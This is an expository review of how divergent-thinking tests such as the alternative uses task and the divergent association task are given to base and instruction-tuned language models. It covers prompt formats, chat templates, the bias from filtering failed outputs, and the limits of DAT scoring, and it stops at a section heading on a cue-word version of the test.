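# Divergent-thinking tests of base and instruction-tuned language models

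## Base models, instruction-tuned models and tests of divergent thinking

Divergent thinking is the production of many different answers to a question that has no single right one. Psychologists have tested it in people since the middle of the twentieth century, with short tasks such as listing unusual uses for a brick or naming nouns that have little to do with each other. Researchers have recently given the same tasks to large language models, programs that generate text by predicting it one piece at a time. A chatbot usually begins as a base model, which has learned only from a very large body of text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which produces an instruction-tuned model, or tuned model. Several groups have found that this further training makes a model's output less varied. Tests of divergent thinking seem a natural way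 to check whether it also makes a model explore less, but psychologists designed them for people, and base and tuned models respond to test questions in very different ways.

### From continuing text to answering questions

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. During pretraining, it learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that the model acquires a map of the statistical distribution of human language, so patterns common in the training text become common in the output and rare ones stay rare. Most of the text comes from the web. The Allen Institute for AI, which published every stage of its work on the Olmo 3 family of models, pretrained them on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). To generate text, a program draws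 one token from the probabilities the model assigns, adds it to the prompt and repeats the step.

This procedure treats a question like any other text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation begins with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, a law on internet gambling, the rights of plant breeders and the weekday on which 2009 began. It includes the right answer, but nothing separates that answer from the plausible web text that follows. A tuned model given the same prompt typically names Bush in a sentence or two, perhaps with his dates in office, and stops. On a creativity test that asks for ten unusual uses of a brick, a base model may produce ten uses, or it may produce a second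 exercise about a paper clip, because worksheets often continue that way.

Post-training, which turns a base model into an instruction-tuned one, usually combines three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model example prompts with good answers, and it learns to imitate them. Lambert says this stage teaches format and the basis of instruction following. Preference tuning then pushes the model towards answers that people, or other models acting as judges, prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, developers train a separate reward model to predict their preferences, and an optimizer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Lambert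 regards preference tuning as largely a matter of style. The newest method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In their standard forms, none of these methods directly rewards a model for giving different answers to the same prompt.

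The boundary between base and instruction-tuned models is blurred, because a recent base model may already have been trained a fair amount on following instructions. Before releasing the Olmo 3 base model, Ettinger and colleagues trained it on a further 100 billion tokens in a stage called "midtraining". They included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the mix to prepare the model for post-training.

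### What the tests ask people to do

The American psychologist J. P. Guilford started the study of divergent thinking. During the Second World War he directed the development of tests to select pilots, bombardiers and navigators for the US Army Air Corps, which strengthened his belief that intelligence consists of many separate abilities. Comrey (1993), in *Joy Paul Guilford*, records that Guilford was particularly aware that ordinary intelligence tests lacked measures of creativity, and that he called for more research on creativity in his 1950 presidential address to the American Psychological Association. His later model of the intellect listed "convergent production" and "divergent production" as different mental operations. Convergent thinking arrives at the one most suitable answer, while divergent thinking produces a range of answers. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming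 unrelated words predicts creativity*, illustrate convergent thinking with the task of finding a word that relates to both *giraffe* and *scarf*, such as *neck*.

The most common test of divergent thinking is the alternative uses task (AUT), which goes back to Guilford and three co-authors. Macmillan's *Instructions for Guilford's Alternate Uses Task* dates their version's copyright to 1960. The person reads the name of an ordinary object and lists as many uses for it as possible. *What Enables Novel Thoughts?* gives the classic question, "What can you do with a brick?" Building a wall is a poor answer because nearly everyone thinks of it.

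The divergent association task (DAT) is much newer and takes most people about a minute and a half. Olson and colleagues devised it and gave it to 8,914 people. Participants try to name ten nouns that differ from one another as much as possible, in all meanings and uses of the words. A computer then scores the list by the average distance in meaning between the words. One of their low-scoring examples lists body parts, including *arm*, *eyes*, *feet* and *hand*, while a high-scoring one includes *hippo*, *machinery*, *tickets* and *violin*. The test doesn't require ideas to be useful, so a person who does well has shown only that they can name things with very different meanings.

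The psychologist E. Paul Torrance built a longer battery of tests on Guilford's work. He had taught and counselled pupils in rural Georgia whom other teachers found difficult, and he came to think that many of them had been in trouble mainly for their off-beat ideas. The first official version of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking appeared in 1966. According to *What do educators need to know about the Torrance Tests* (Abdulla Alabbasi, Paek and colleagues, 2022), the verbal half takes 45 minutes. Test-takers spend five minutes each on writing questions about a picture, guessing at the causes of what it shows, and guessing at the consequences. Three ten-minute activities follow: improving a product, finding unusual uses for something like cardboard or tin cans, and working out what would happen in an impossible situation. In *Evaluating the predictive validity of four divergent thinking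 tasks*, the product was a stuffed toy monkey and the impossible situation was a fog so thick that only people's feet remained visible. Scorers rate the answers for qualities such as fluency (the number of relevant ideas) and originality (how rare the ideas are).

### Why tuning might lower the scores, and why it might raise them

Post-training might be expected to reduce divergent thinking because making preferred answers more likely makes other answers less likely. A model that puts most of its probability on a few answers will tend to give less varied responses. In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), Yang and Holtzman measured this concentration with a "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible next steps at each point in a text. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) summarises their result as a drop from about 12 in base models to about 1.2 in aligned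 ones (models after preference tuning). Over ten tokens, a steady factor of 12 would allow about 62 billion continuations, and a steady factor of 1.2 about six. Yang and Holtzman hypothesise that tuning does not rebuild the model's knowledge but steers it towards stock opening words such as "Sure", after which even a base model has few likely continuations.

Results outside the standard creativity tests follow the same pattern. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) found that base models did better than their aligned versions on tasks that call for unpredictable output, including random numbers, rock-paper-scissors and creative writing. When asked to pick a random number, the aligned models chose 7 too often. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar contrast between the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. Each version answered 200 factual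 questions ten times, and the experimenters grouped answers with similar wording. The base version averaged 9.26 groups per question and the tuned version 3.58. This is a large drop, but the questions tested truthfulness, so a user may want all ten answers to agree. The grouping was also based on shared word pairs, so two phrasings of the same fact could count as different answers.

The opposite prediction is that tuned models should score higher, because the tests require following instructions and tuned models have had extensive training in doing so. A person taking the DAT must supply single nouns, leave out proper names and choose words that differ as much as possible in all their meanings. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* used a task about imaginary events, such as the end of gravity, and told people to aim for ideas that others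 would find clever or unusual and to keep typing for the full three minutes. People who miss an instruction like these lose marks, even if their associations are rich. Olson and colleagues found that human scores below 50 on the DAT often came from misreading the task, for example by naming opposites such as *day* and *night*.

Researchers who build on both kinds of model assume that base models produce more diverse output and aligned models follow instructions better. *CreativeInstruct* (2026), for example, describes a method for making tuned models more creative by training a single model to switch between the two. If this assumption is right, a model's test score could rise after tuning because it follows instructions better, even though its ideas have become less varied.

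### Diversity inside one answer and across many

The two predictions are easier to reconcile than they look, because "diverse" can describe either the words within one response or the responses across repeated samples. Suppose one model answers the DAT with *violin*, *glacier*, *tax*, *mushroom* and six other unrelated nouns, and gives the same list every time. Its within-response divergence is high because the words are far apart in meaning, but it has no across-sample diversity. Suppose another model lists ten birds the first time, ten kitchen tools the second and ten vegetables the third. Its across-sample diversity is high, but each list has low within-response divergence because its words are closely related.

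Real models come close to the made-up case. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, ran the DAT forty times on the base version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and forty times on its tuned version. The average score rose from 77.2 to 81.2 with tuning. Yet across forty lists, which had space for 400 different words, the base version used 351 and the tuned version used 15. The word *apple* appeared in every one of the tuned version's lists. A researcher who looked only at the score would conclude that tuning had made this model slightly more divergent, even though its answers had become far more alike.

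Concentrated probability directly affects variety across samples. It implies much less about the distance between items in a single list, since a sharply peaked distribution can peak on a list of unrelated nouns as easily as on a list of birds. Skill at following instructions mainly affects the single list, because the DAT requires words that differ from each other, not from those in earlier lists. Both predictions can therefore be correct about the same model. The question seldom comes up with people, because they normally take the test once. Schapiro and colleagues would expect variety within a list and variety across lists to go together in people, based on an old theory that creative people have many remote associations of similar strength, while others have a few strong, stereotyped ones.

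### Comparing a model with its own base

A study can attribute a difference in divergent-thinking scores to tuning only if it compares a base model with a tuned model made from it, on the same task. Pretraining is then the same for both models and cannot explain the difference. Most published comparisons do not meet this condition. If a tuned model from one company scores below a base model from another, the cause could be size, training text, architecture or the way each company splits text into tokens. Comparing a chatbot with a group of people is even less informative about tuning, because the chatbot could outscore them even if tuning had halved the range of its answers.

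Suitable pairs are not always available. Companies often publish only the tuned version, and Ettinger and colleagues note that no base model is available even for Qwen 3 32B, whose weights can be downloaded. The main study by Schapiro and colleagues covers 55 tuned models from ten providers, but its matched comparison on the DAT covers five pairs. Fully open models provide more versions to compare. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from one base model. One branch learned to reason at length before answering, another learned to reply directly, and a third went straight to reinforcement learning without SFT. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses similar checkpoints for OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 as well. Researchers can use such checkpoints to investigate which stage of post-training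 changed the output, whereas a single before-and-after pair shows only the total change.

Comparing a base model with its own instruction-tuned version still requires some controls. Both need the same sampling settings, and *The Alignment Tax* also compressed both of its models in the same way so that compression could not explain the gap between them. Prompts are harder to match, because wording that suits a tuned model may give a base model nothing sensible to continue. If the base model's training already included instruction data, the comparison measures only what post-training added and may understate the full effect of teaching a model to follow instructions.

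### A human test with a different kind of test-taker

Even a clean comparison depends on what the score means. Psychologists trust the DAT because people who do well on it tend to do well on other tests. Olson and colleagues found correlations of 0.32 to 0.50 with originality on the AUT, depending on the sample, and people who repeated the DAT two weeks later got similar scores (a correlation of 0.73). The link to real-life creativity is weaker. Schapiro and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which AUT scores have a correlation of only about 0.17 to 0.22 with self-reported creative achievement. The tests also don't all measure the same talent. Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.06 between the verbal and drawing halves of the Torrance tests.

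All these figures describe people. *Position* (2025) argues against giving human tests to AI systems, noting that a language model does not come from the population on which psychologists calibrated the test. The trait may not carry over, since theories of human traits are based on beings with bodies and social lives. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that a tightly constrained prompt may measure instruction following instead of the trait, and that a well-known test item may call up text from the training data. Uses for a brick are an obvious candidate for recall. The wording of a test can also differ between people and models. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), the instructions asked people for "creative uses" of an object but asked models only for "uses".

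Schapiro and colleagues show that a high DAT score can require little creativity. They wrote a short program that starts from a random noun and repeatedly adds the noun farthest, on average, from those it already has. It averaged 94.1 on the DAT, against 78.4 for people and 81.1 for the 55 tuned models. Among those models, higher DAT scores went with better results on three creative-writing benchmarks, so the test does measure something of value. But the scores did not predict how varied a model's repeated answers were on either of two benchmarks built to measure that.

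This problem most affects claims that models are more creative than people. Within a matched pair, the same scoring rule applies to both versions, so a reliable difference means that tuning changed the answers. Tuning may have widened the model's associations, taught it to understand the instructions, or led it to repeat one good list of unrelated words, as the forty *apple*s from Mistral 7B suggest.

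## How a base model is given a test written for people

A person taking the alternative uses task reads the instruction and starts writing. A base model continues documents, so an experimenter has to find a text that would naturally continue with a set of answers. Tuned models can need extra prompting when the task is to continue a text. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave base and tuned models the first 500 words of human-written texts and compared what came next with the originals. The base models continued the texts, while the tuned models tended to answer questions in the passage, summarise it or rate it, and needed an added instruction to continue in the same style. On a creativity test, the base model needs the extra prompting, and the kind of prompting can change its score.

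### Four ways to ask about a tin can

Here is one item from the alternative uses task in the four usual formats:

| Format | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | List ten creative uses for a tin can. |
| Document-style frame | Readers sent in their cleverest ideas for reusing a tin can. The ten best were: 1. |
| Worked examples | Creative uses for a brick: doorstop; bookend; spice grinder. Creative uses for a shoe: plant pot; hammer; puppet. Creative uses for a tin can: |
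| Chat template | A marker that opens the user's turn, the plain instruction, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn |

A base model given the same plain instruction as a person may continue it with more exercises instead of answers. A base model whose pretraining mix included instruction data will probably do better, for reasons unrelated to the range of its ideas. Ending the prompt with a cue for the answer helps. The DAT prompt in *CreativityPrism* (2025), a benchmark of model creativity, ends with "Your answer:", which makes an answer the obvious continuation.

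A document-style frame goes further and presents the test as a passage that might appear on a web page. West and Potts note that their base model often needed instructions "framed more contextually" than a direct command. The drawback is that the frame adds content to the test. A base model will imitate whichever source the frame implies, and a list of readers' "cleverest ideas" implies a different standard from a child's homework.

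Even with a good frame, a base model may not stay on task. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) compared five base models with their tuned versions on story writing. They gave the base models a story premise followed by "The story is as follows:", and often got repetitive text or something that was not a story. They then gave both versions of each model the first 20 tokens of a human-written story as well, using a different opening for each of the 50 samples per premise. This kept the base models on task, but it also added some human variety to every set of stories. An experimenter who similarly supplied the start of a person's first answer on the AUT would have to leave that answer out of the score.

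Worked examples can make a base model follow instructions surprisingly well. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes a method that puts one, three or eight sample questions with good answers before the real question. With these examples, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 4.63 for the quality of its answers, against 4.44 for its official tuned version. On a divergent-thinking test, though, the examples reveal part of the answer. In the table, *doorstop* and *bookend* both use a brick as a weight, which may steer the model towards uses for a heavy tin. The examples also show how long an answer should be and how odd it may get, and a model that copies their pattern will stop after three uses. Peeperkorn and colleagues avoided worked examples because the examples would have introduced variation that made the models harder to compare. An experimenter who needs them can rotate several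 sets and give the same sets to both versions of the model.

The chat template is the format in which developers train tuned models to hold conversations. It may include a system message, a general instruction that comes before the user's words. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) put the description of the AUT in the system message and only the object's name, followed by "Uses:", in the user's message. The template can also add wording. West and Potts told the tuned version of Llama 3.1 that it was an expert at following human instructions, but their format for the base model did not include this sentence. Because a base model may never have learned what the template's markers mean, experimenters usually leave them out for the base version and keep them for the tuned one, as Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) did with OLMo 2 in *I've Seen How This Goes*. Any difference in the answers then combines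 the effects of the tuning and the template.

### What the chat template does to the answers

The effect of the template can be large. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five tuned models the same tasks with and without their chat templates. The models were versions of Llama 3, Tulu 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Phi-3.5 with at most about 8 billion parameters. Each comparison used two prompts on the same tuned model, so it shows what the template does after tuning but not how the model differs from its base.

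The nine tasks included explaining everyday facts, finishing stories and recommending books. For six of them, Yun and colleagues took 512 prompts per task and generated ten responses to each. They embedded every response and averaged the semantic distance between responses to the same prompt. For the three most open tasks, they generated 1,024 responses to a single request, had GPT-4o label each one by topic, place or title, and measured how evenly the labels were spread. All nine tasks used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9.

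Answers were more varied with the bare instruction than with the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one set of short stories, the average distance between Llama 3's completions was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. When asked for random news, a model wrote overwhelmingly about science with its template, but also covered sports, health and politics without it. The four exceptions came from three models and include Qwen2.5's book recommendations, which were slightly more varied with the template.

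Yun and colleagues then tested two variants of the template. One replaced the real markers with meaningless ones, and the other removed the markers but kept the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both gave less varied answers than the bare instruction, so writing the test as a dialogue can narrow the output even without special markers. Asking for creativity did not reliably help either. With a small Llama model, adding such a request to the template raised the variety of stories only from 0.329 to 0.343, while the bare instruction reached 0.477. The request made travel recommendations more varied than the bare instruction did, but book recommendations much less varied. The usual AUT instruction already asks for creative uses, but these results give little reason to expect that wording to cancel the template's effect.

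Some of the extra variety without a template could come from answers that stray from the task rather than from creativity. The measures reward distance between answers whether or not the answers follow the prompt, and a tuned model follows instructions badly without its template. Yun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on instruction data and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of following explicit instructions. The model scored 0.31 with the template and 0.16 without it, slightly below its base model's 0.18.

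Another of their experiments suggests that wandering is not the whole explanation. They trained a second version of the Llama model on the same instruction data with all the chat formatting removed, and prompted it with bare instructions. It scored 0.31 on IFEval, as high as the version with the template, yet its answers were more varied on eight of the nine tasks. The model seems to learn during training to associate chat formatting with a narrow kind of answer. On this evidence, the chat format causes part of the apparent effect of learning to follow instructions.

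Peeperkorn and colleagues helped to separate the effects of tuning and the chat template by testing each base model with a text-completion prompt, its tuned version with the same prompt, and the tuned version again with its chat template. All five tuned models wrote less varied stories than their base models, and the template typically reduced variety further. The template therefore accounts for part of the gap in their results, but tuning reduced variety even when the prompt was the same.

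Researchers disagree about which format is fair to a tuned model. *LLM DNA* (2025) presents a method for inferring which models are related from their answers. The method was 1 to 3% more accurate when the tuned models had no template, and the paper argues that omitting templates makes comparisons with base models fairer. This argument is good when the aim is to find out what two models have in common, but weaker for a test with rules, because a tuned model loses much of its skill at following rules without the template. Reporting the tuned model's score both with and without the template avoids having to choose.

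### Where an answer ends and what counts as one

A tuned model normally produces a special token when its answer is complete. After listing ten uses for a tin can, a base model may continue with an eleventh, or with unrelated text such as an advertisement. The experimenter therefore sets a maximum length or a rule such as stopping at the first blank line. Stopping too early removes good answers, while stopping too late includes unrelated text in the score or credits the model with sixty uses when people had only two minutes to write.

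A model generating text with no natural end can also get stuck repeating itself. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) sampled sixteen models without chat templates, using neutral openings such as "Actually,". They defined a loop as a phrase of at least ten characters that repeated at least five times in a row and made up at least 5% of the output. Loops appeared in 1.9% of the texts from DeepSeek models and 10.3% of those from Qwen models, and more than 96% of them continued until the output reached its length limit. Kwon and Zou cut each output where the loop began. That is reasonable for their purpose, but on the AUT it would make a failed answer look like a short, tidy one.

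A program then parses the text into separate answers. Tuned models complicate this step too. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, the models often explained their choice of words until the experimenters told them to separate the uses with semicolons and write nothing else.

Small differences in layout can also affect a computed score. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), the experimenters rewrote every answer to an AUT item about a rope to begin "A potential use of the rope is" before computing its embedding. Without a step like this, a base model that mixes numbered items with full sentences could look more varied than it is.

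### GPT-3 takes the alternative uses task

All these choices appear in an early and influential test. *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (Stevenson, Smal and colleagues, 2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with 42 students at the University of Amsterdam, using a book, a fork and a tin can as the objects. The students had two minutes per object to type, in Dutch, as many creative uses as they could think of.

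Stevenson and colleagues gave GPT-3 more help. Before the main test, they ran two sets of trials to find the engine, prompt and settings that gave the most valid and most creative answers. In the prompt they chose, they explained that creative ideas strike people as clever, unusual, humorous or different, and asked for nine or ten uses. They drew the temperature from a range of 0.65 to 0.80. They also set two penalties to 1, which made the model less likely to reuse words already in its text. They ran the model 144 times, and it produced 820 uses, an average of fewer than six per run.

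The researchers translated the students' 823 answers into English and removed numbering and stock phrases, such as "Use a fork to", that might have identified the model's answers. Two trained judges, who did not know which answers came from people, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for originality, usefulness and surprise. Dropping invalid and incomplete answers removed about 5% of GPT-3's answers and 6% of the students', leaving 781 and 774. This also raised the judges' measured agreement on originality from 0.57 to 0.78.

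The students' answers were more original (p = 0.004) and marginally more surprising (p = 0.05) than GPT-3's. The students also covered more categories of use for the tin can, relative to the number of answers they gave. GPT-3's answers were more useful, and this was the largest difference. Stevenson and colleagues questioned whether the comparison was fair, because they had optimised the instructions for the model and given people only minimal ones.

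GPT-3 began as a base model, but Stevenson and colleagues almost certainly tested text-davinci-002, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* groups with its instruction-following models. They call their engine "davinci-002", and the same announcement describes a base model with that name, but it presents that model as new in July 2023, a year after the study appeared. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post correcting a widespread belief that RLHF had produced text-davinci-002, OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human raters had given seven out of seven.

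The study therefore compares people with an instruction-tuned model and cannot show how a base model would have done. Because of the model's name, anyone collecting results from different papers could still confuse it with the later davinci-002. Milička and colleagues used davinci-002 because it was a base model and unlikely to have learned from the output of other language models.

### How discarding failures changes the score

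The filter in that study removed similar shares from both sides. The shares may be very different for a base model and its tuned version, and this can matter on the DAT. The test requires ten nouns, and researchers usually score a list, whether from a model or a person, only if at least seven are valid. *Past Psychedelic Use Predicts Divergent Thinking* (2026) reports dropping lists with fewer than seven correctly spelled nouns, along with scores below 50. These rules removed 742 entries, about one in eight, and left 5,163.

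If each word a model produces is valid with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that exactly *k* of the ten words are valid is C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from ten. When *p* is 0.70, the chances of seven, eight, nine and ten valid words are 26.7%, 23.3%, 12.1% and 2.8%, so about 65% of lists have at least seven valid words and are kept. When *p* is 0.95, about 99.9% are kept. If a base model had the lower rate and a tuned model the higher one, the published averages would cover nearly all of the tuned model's lists but only about two thirds of the base model's, selected for having enough valid words.

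Real failures tend to cluster, because a base model that starts an essay instead of a list loses all ten words at once. If 30% of its attempts were essays and the rest were perfect lists, 70% would be valid. Independent errors give a similar figure, but they are mistakes within lists rather than failures to produce a list.

Discarding invalid lists can bias the base model's average in either direction. Suppose the base model's surviving lists average 80 on the DAT and the tuned model's average 78. If the discarded 35% would have averaged 65 with their errors repaired, the base model's full average would be about 75, and the filter would have reversed the ranking. But the base model may also draw on unusual parts of its training text and produce technical terms, foreign words or rare spellings that the scoring program does not recognise. If the lists discarded for this reason would have averaged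 90, the full average would be 83.5, and the published 80 would understate the model's range. The rule against scores below 50 adds another bias. In people, a very low score often means that they misunderstood the task, but in a model it may be the narrow output that the test is meant to detect.

Some experimenters, including West and Potts, sample until they have enough valid outputs. This gives each model the same number of answers, but the answers still come from a selected part of its output. If 65% of outputs are valid, getting 40 valid DAT lists takes about 62 attempts, and readers will not know about the 22 discarded attempts unless the paper reports them.

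The simplest remedy is to report how many attempts each model needed and why the others failed, with separate counts for whole lists and single words. A second average that counts failures as zero shows how much the score depends on the filter. In the example above, the base model's score would fall from 80 to 52, while the tuned model's would stay at about 78. This second average is a poor measure of divergent thinking because it mixes the range of a model's ideas with its ability to follow the rules, so it should accompany the filtered average rather than replace it.

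Researchers can also repeat the test with several prompts of each kind and report the range of scores. If the base model beats its tuned version with one document-style prompt and loses with another, the choice of prompt explains the result at least as well as tuning.

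## The divergent association task: how it is scored and what it rewards

The divergent association task needs no judges. A short program scores any list with enough valid nouns, so researchers can score thousands of lists at almost no cost. The score measures only how far apart the words are in meaning. In people, that distance seems to reflect something about creative thinking, but a language model can reach the same distance in other ways, such as using rare words or no longer following the task.

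### From ten nouns to one score

The program takes the first seven valid nouns and ignores the rest, so a person can misspell three words and still get a score. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, explain that most answers contain at least seven valid words and that results are stable when more words count. Seven words form 21 pairs. The program looks up an embedding for each word, computes the cosine similarity of each pair and subtracts it from one. The DAT score is 100 times the average of these distances:

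DAT = 100 × (1/21) × Σ (1 − cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ))

Here *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the embeddings of two words in the list, and the sum runs over all 21 pairs. The cosine is near 1 when two words appear in very similar contexts and near 0 when their contexts have little in common.

For example, if the three pairs in a three-word list have cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their distances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The average is 0.8, so the list scores 80. Scores could in theory run from 0 to 200, because cosines can be negative. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, put the practical limits at about 6 and 110, with most scores between 50 and 100.

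The embeddings usually come from GloVe, which gives each word one list of numbers based on the words that occur near it in a large body of text. *Bat* therefore has a single embedding that mixes the animal with the sports equipment, although the instructions ask for words that differ in all their meanings.

One word can change the score substantially because it belongs to six of the 21 pairs. If every pair in a list has a distance of 80, replacing one noun with another that lies at 100 from the other six raises the score from 80 to 85.7. Human scores have a standard deviation of 6.4 in the data that Schapiro and colleagues use, so this replacement raises the score by nearly one standard deviation.

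Olson and colleagues justified the test by showing that people's scores were fairly stable over two weeks and rose with their originality on the alternative uses task. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues note that the scores also correlated with success at finding a word that links two others and at solving insight and analytical problems. These correlations make the test look useful but less specific to divergent thinking, because a score that also predicts analytical problem-solving may partly reflect verbal ability or care with instructions.

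Chen and Ding explain why the distance between words should reflect how a person thinks. People retrieve words by moving through a network of associations, so someone who has just written *dog* will tend to think of *cat*. To do well, they have to reject the closely related word and find a remote one. The test is valid to the extent that test-takers tend to think of related words and differ in how well they overcome that tendency. Chen and Ding argue that language models should have similar associations because they learned from text that people wrote.

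### GPT-4 against the average person

In their main test, Chen and Ding compared the DAT scores of five instruction-tuned models with each other and with those of 8,572 people. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo came from OpenAI. Oasst-Llama-30B and Vicuna-13B were versions of Meta's Llama that other groups had trained to follow instructions, and ChatGLM-6B came from a separate Chinese model family.

For their main result, Chen and Ding used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. GPT-4 scored 89.1, higher than 96.1% of the people. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 80.8, a little above the human average, and the other three models scored lower. Greedy decoding should give the same list every time, so 89.1 is the score of one list and doesn't show how much GPT-4's scores vary. One GPT-4 list in the paper begins with *giraffe*, *microscope*, *volcano* and *tambourine*. An appendix charts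 the greedy scores of additional models, but its text does not identify any of them as base models or compare a model with its own base.

The study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues is much larger. Its 100,000 human participants took the test on the DAT website, and the researchers balanced the sample by sex and across five age groups. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, and smaller open models such as Pythia, StableLM, RedPajama and Vicuna. The researchers used the instruction-tuned version of every model because these versions follow chat prompts better. They collected 500 lists per model, starting a new conversation for each list.

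GPT-4 beat the human average, Gemini Pro roughly matched it, and Vicuna did about as well as the much larger GPT-3.5. GPT-4-turbo scored clearly below the older GPT-4. It was also very repetitive, with *ocean* appearing in more than 90% of its lists, while the most common word among people, *car*, appeared in 1.4% of theirs.

In a wider comparison that included models released up to June 2025, several models scored higher than the average person, but none reached the average of the top-scoring half of people. Jay Olson, also an author of this study, stressed the second result in the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*. That standard is demanding because the researchers chose the top half by its scores on the same test, so its average includes some good luck that would fade on a retest. They did not select the top half of each model's lists in the same way.

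The two studies rank GPT-4 differently against people. In the later study, its best average was 85.6, at the highest temperature, which beat only 72% of human scores. The 3.5-point drop from Chen and Ding's figure explains only part of the change in rank, because the human samples also differ. If human scores are normally distributed with the mean of 78.4 and standard deviation of 6.4 that Schapiro and colleagues report, a score of 85.6 would beat about 87% of people. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, pooled 26,585 people with a mean of 80.86 and a standard deviation of 6.58, and the same score would beat about 76% of them. A claim that a model "outperforms 96% of humans" therefore depends heavily on the human sample.

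### Rare words and random nouns

Rare words tend to raise the score. A common word such as *table* appears in a vast number of sentences in GloVe's training text, but a rare word appears in only a few, so its embedding is partly noise. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a nearly random direction is almost perpendicular to most others. The rare word's cosine with most other words is therefore close to 0, and it is measured as distant from them regardless of its meaning.

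Chen and Ding measured rarity by surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's frequency. With natural logarithms, a word that appears once per thousand words has a surprisal of 6.9, and one that appears once per million has 13.8. Lists with higher average surprisal had higher DAT scores, both for people's lists and for lists of randomly chosen nouns. When Chen and Ding controlled for surprisal, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo still beat the average person, but GPT-4's advantage shrank. Oasst-Llama-30B's lead over Vicuna-13B also depended partly on rarer words.

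The instructions forbid specialised vocabulary, but the usual checks cover only spelling and whether a word is a noun. A human list that Chen and Ding give as an example includes *flagellate*, a biological term for a kind of single-celled organism. A base model that uses technical terms could likewise score higher than its tuned version, which follows the instructions and keeps to everyday words.

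The second artifact is more serious. Chen and Ding wrote a simple program that drew nouns at random from WordNet, a large database of English words and their meanings. Its lists scored higher than those of most people and most models. This is unsurprising, because a dictionary contains tens of thousands of nouns and most pairs of them are unrelated. Drawing *dog* does not make the program more likely to draw *cat*, whereas people and models have to overcome such associations.

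Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) tested this observation systematically in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*. They collected 500 answers from each of 15 tuned GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models at each temperature setting that the model supported, and drew 500 lists of random WordNet nouns for comparison. They scored the lists with Sentence-BERT instead of GloVe. Sentence-BERT builds embeddings from fragments of words, so it has more information to use when a word is rare. No model family scored higher than the random nouns at any temperature.

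Nakajima and colleagues found that Sentence-BERT scores depended less on surprisal than GloVe scores did, although the two methods ranked the models similarly (a rank correlation of 0.73). If the random nouns had scored higher only because GloVe overrates rare words, switching to Sentence-BERT should have reduced or eliminated their advantage.

In a second comparison in the same paper, the researchers asked the models for ten words that would maximise the "Divergent Association Task (DAT) score". Most model families scored higher with this request than with the ordinary instructions. A model may have learned about the test, and what kind of list scores well, from its pretraining data. A base model and its tuned version share that data, but the tuned version is probably better at using what it learned when a prompt describes the task.

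Nakajima and colleagues conclude that the DAT is not a valid measure of creativity in language models. Earlier results partly support the test, because they show that the tuned models were responding to the task and not producing unrelated words by accident. When Chen and Ding asked their models simply to write ten nouns, the words tended to be more closely related than under the DAT instructions. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues ran a similar control with the prompt "make a list of 10 words", and every model scored significantly higher with the DAT instructions.

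Both findings can be true. The control prompts show that tuned models choose words that are further apart in meaning when asked to, while the random nouns show that a list can score high without any deliberate choice. This second problem is minor when testing people, since a person cannot easily pick ten nouns at random from the whole dictionary. It is a greater concern for a base model, which may stop following the instructions and produce a string of unrelated nouns. The program will give that list a high score, just as it does for nouns drawn at random from the dictionary.

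### A version with a cue word

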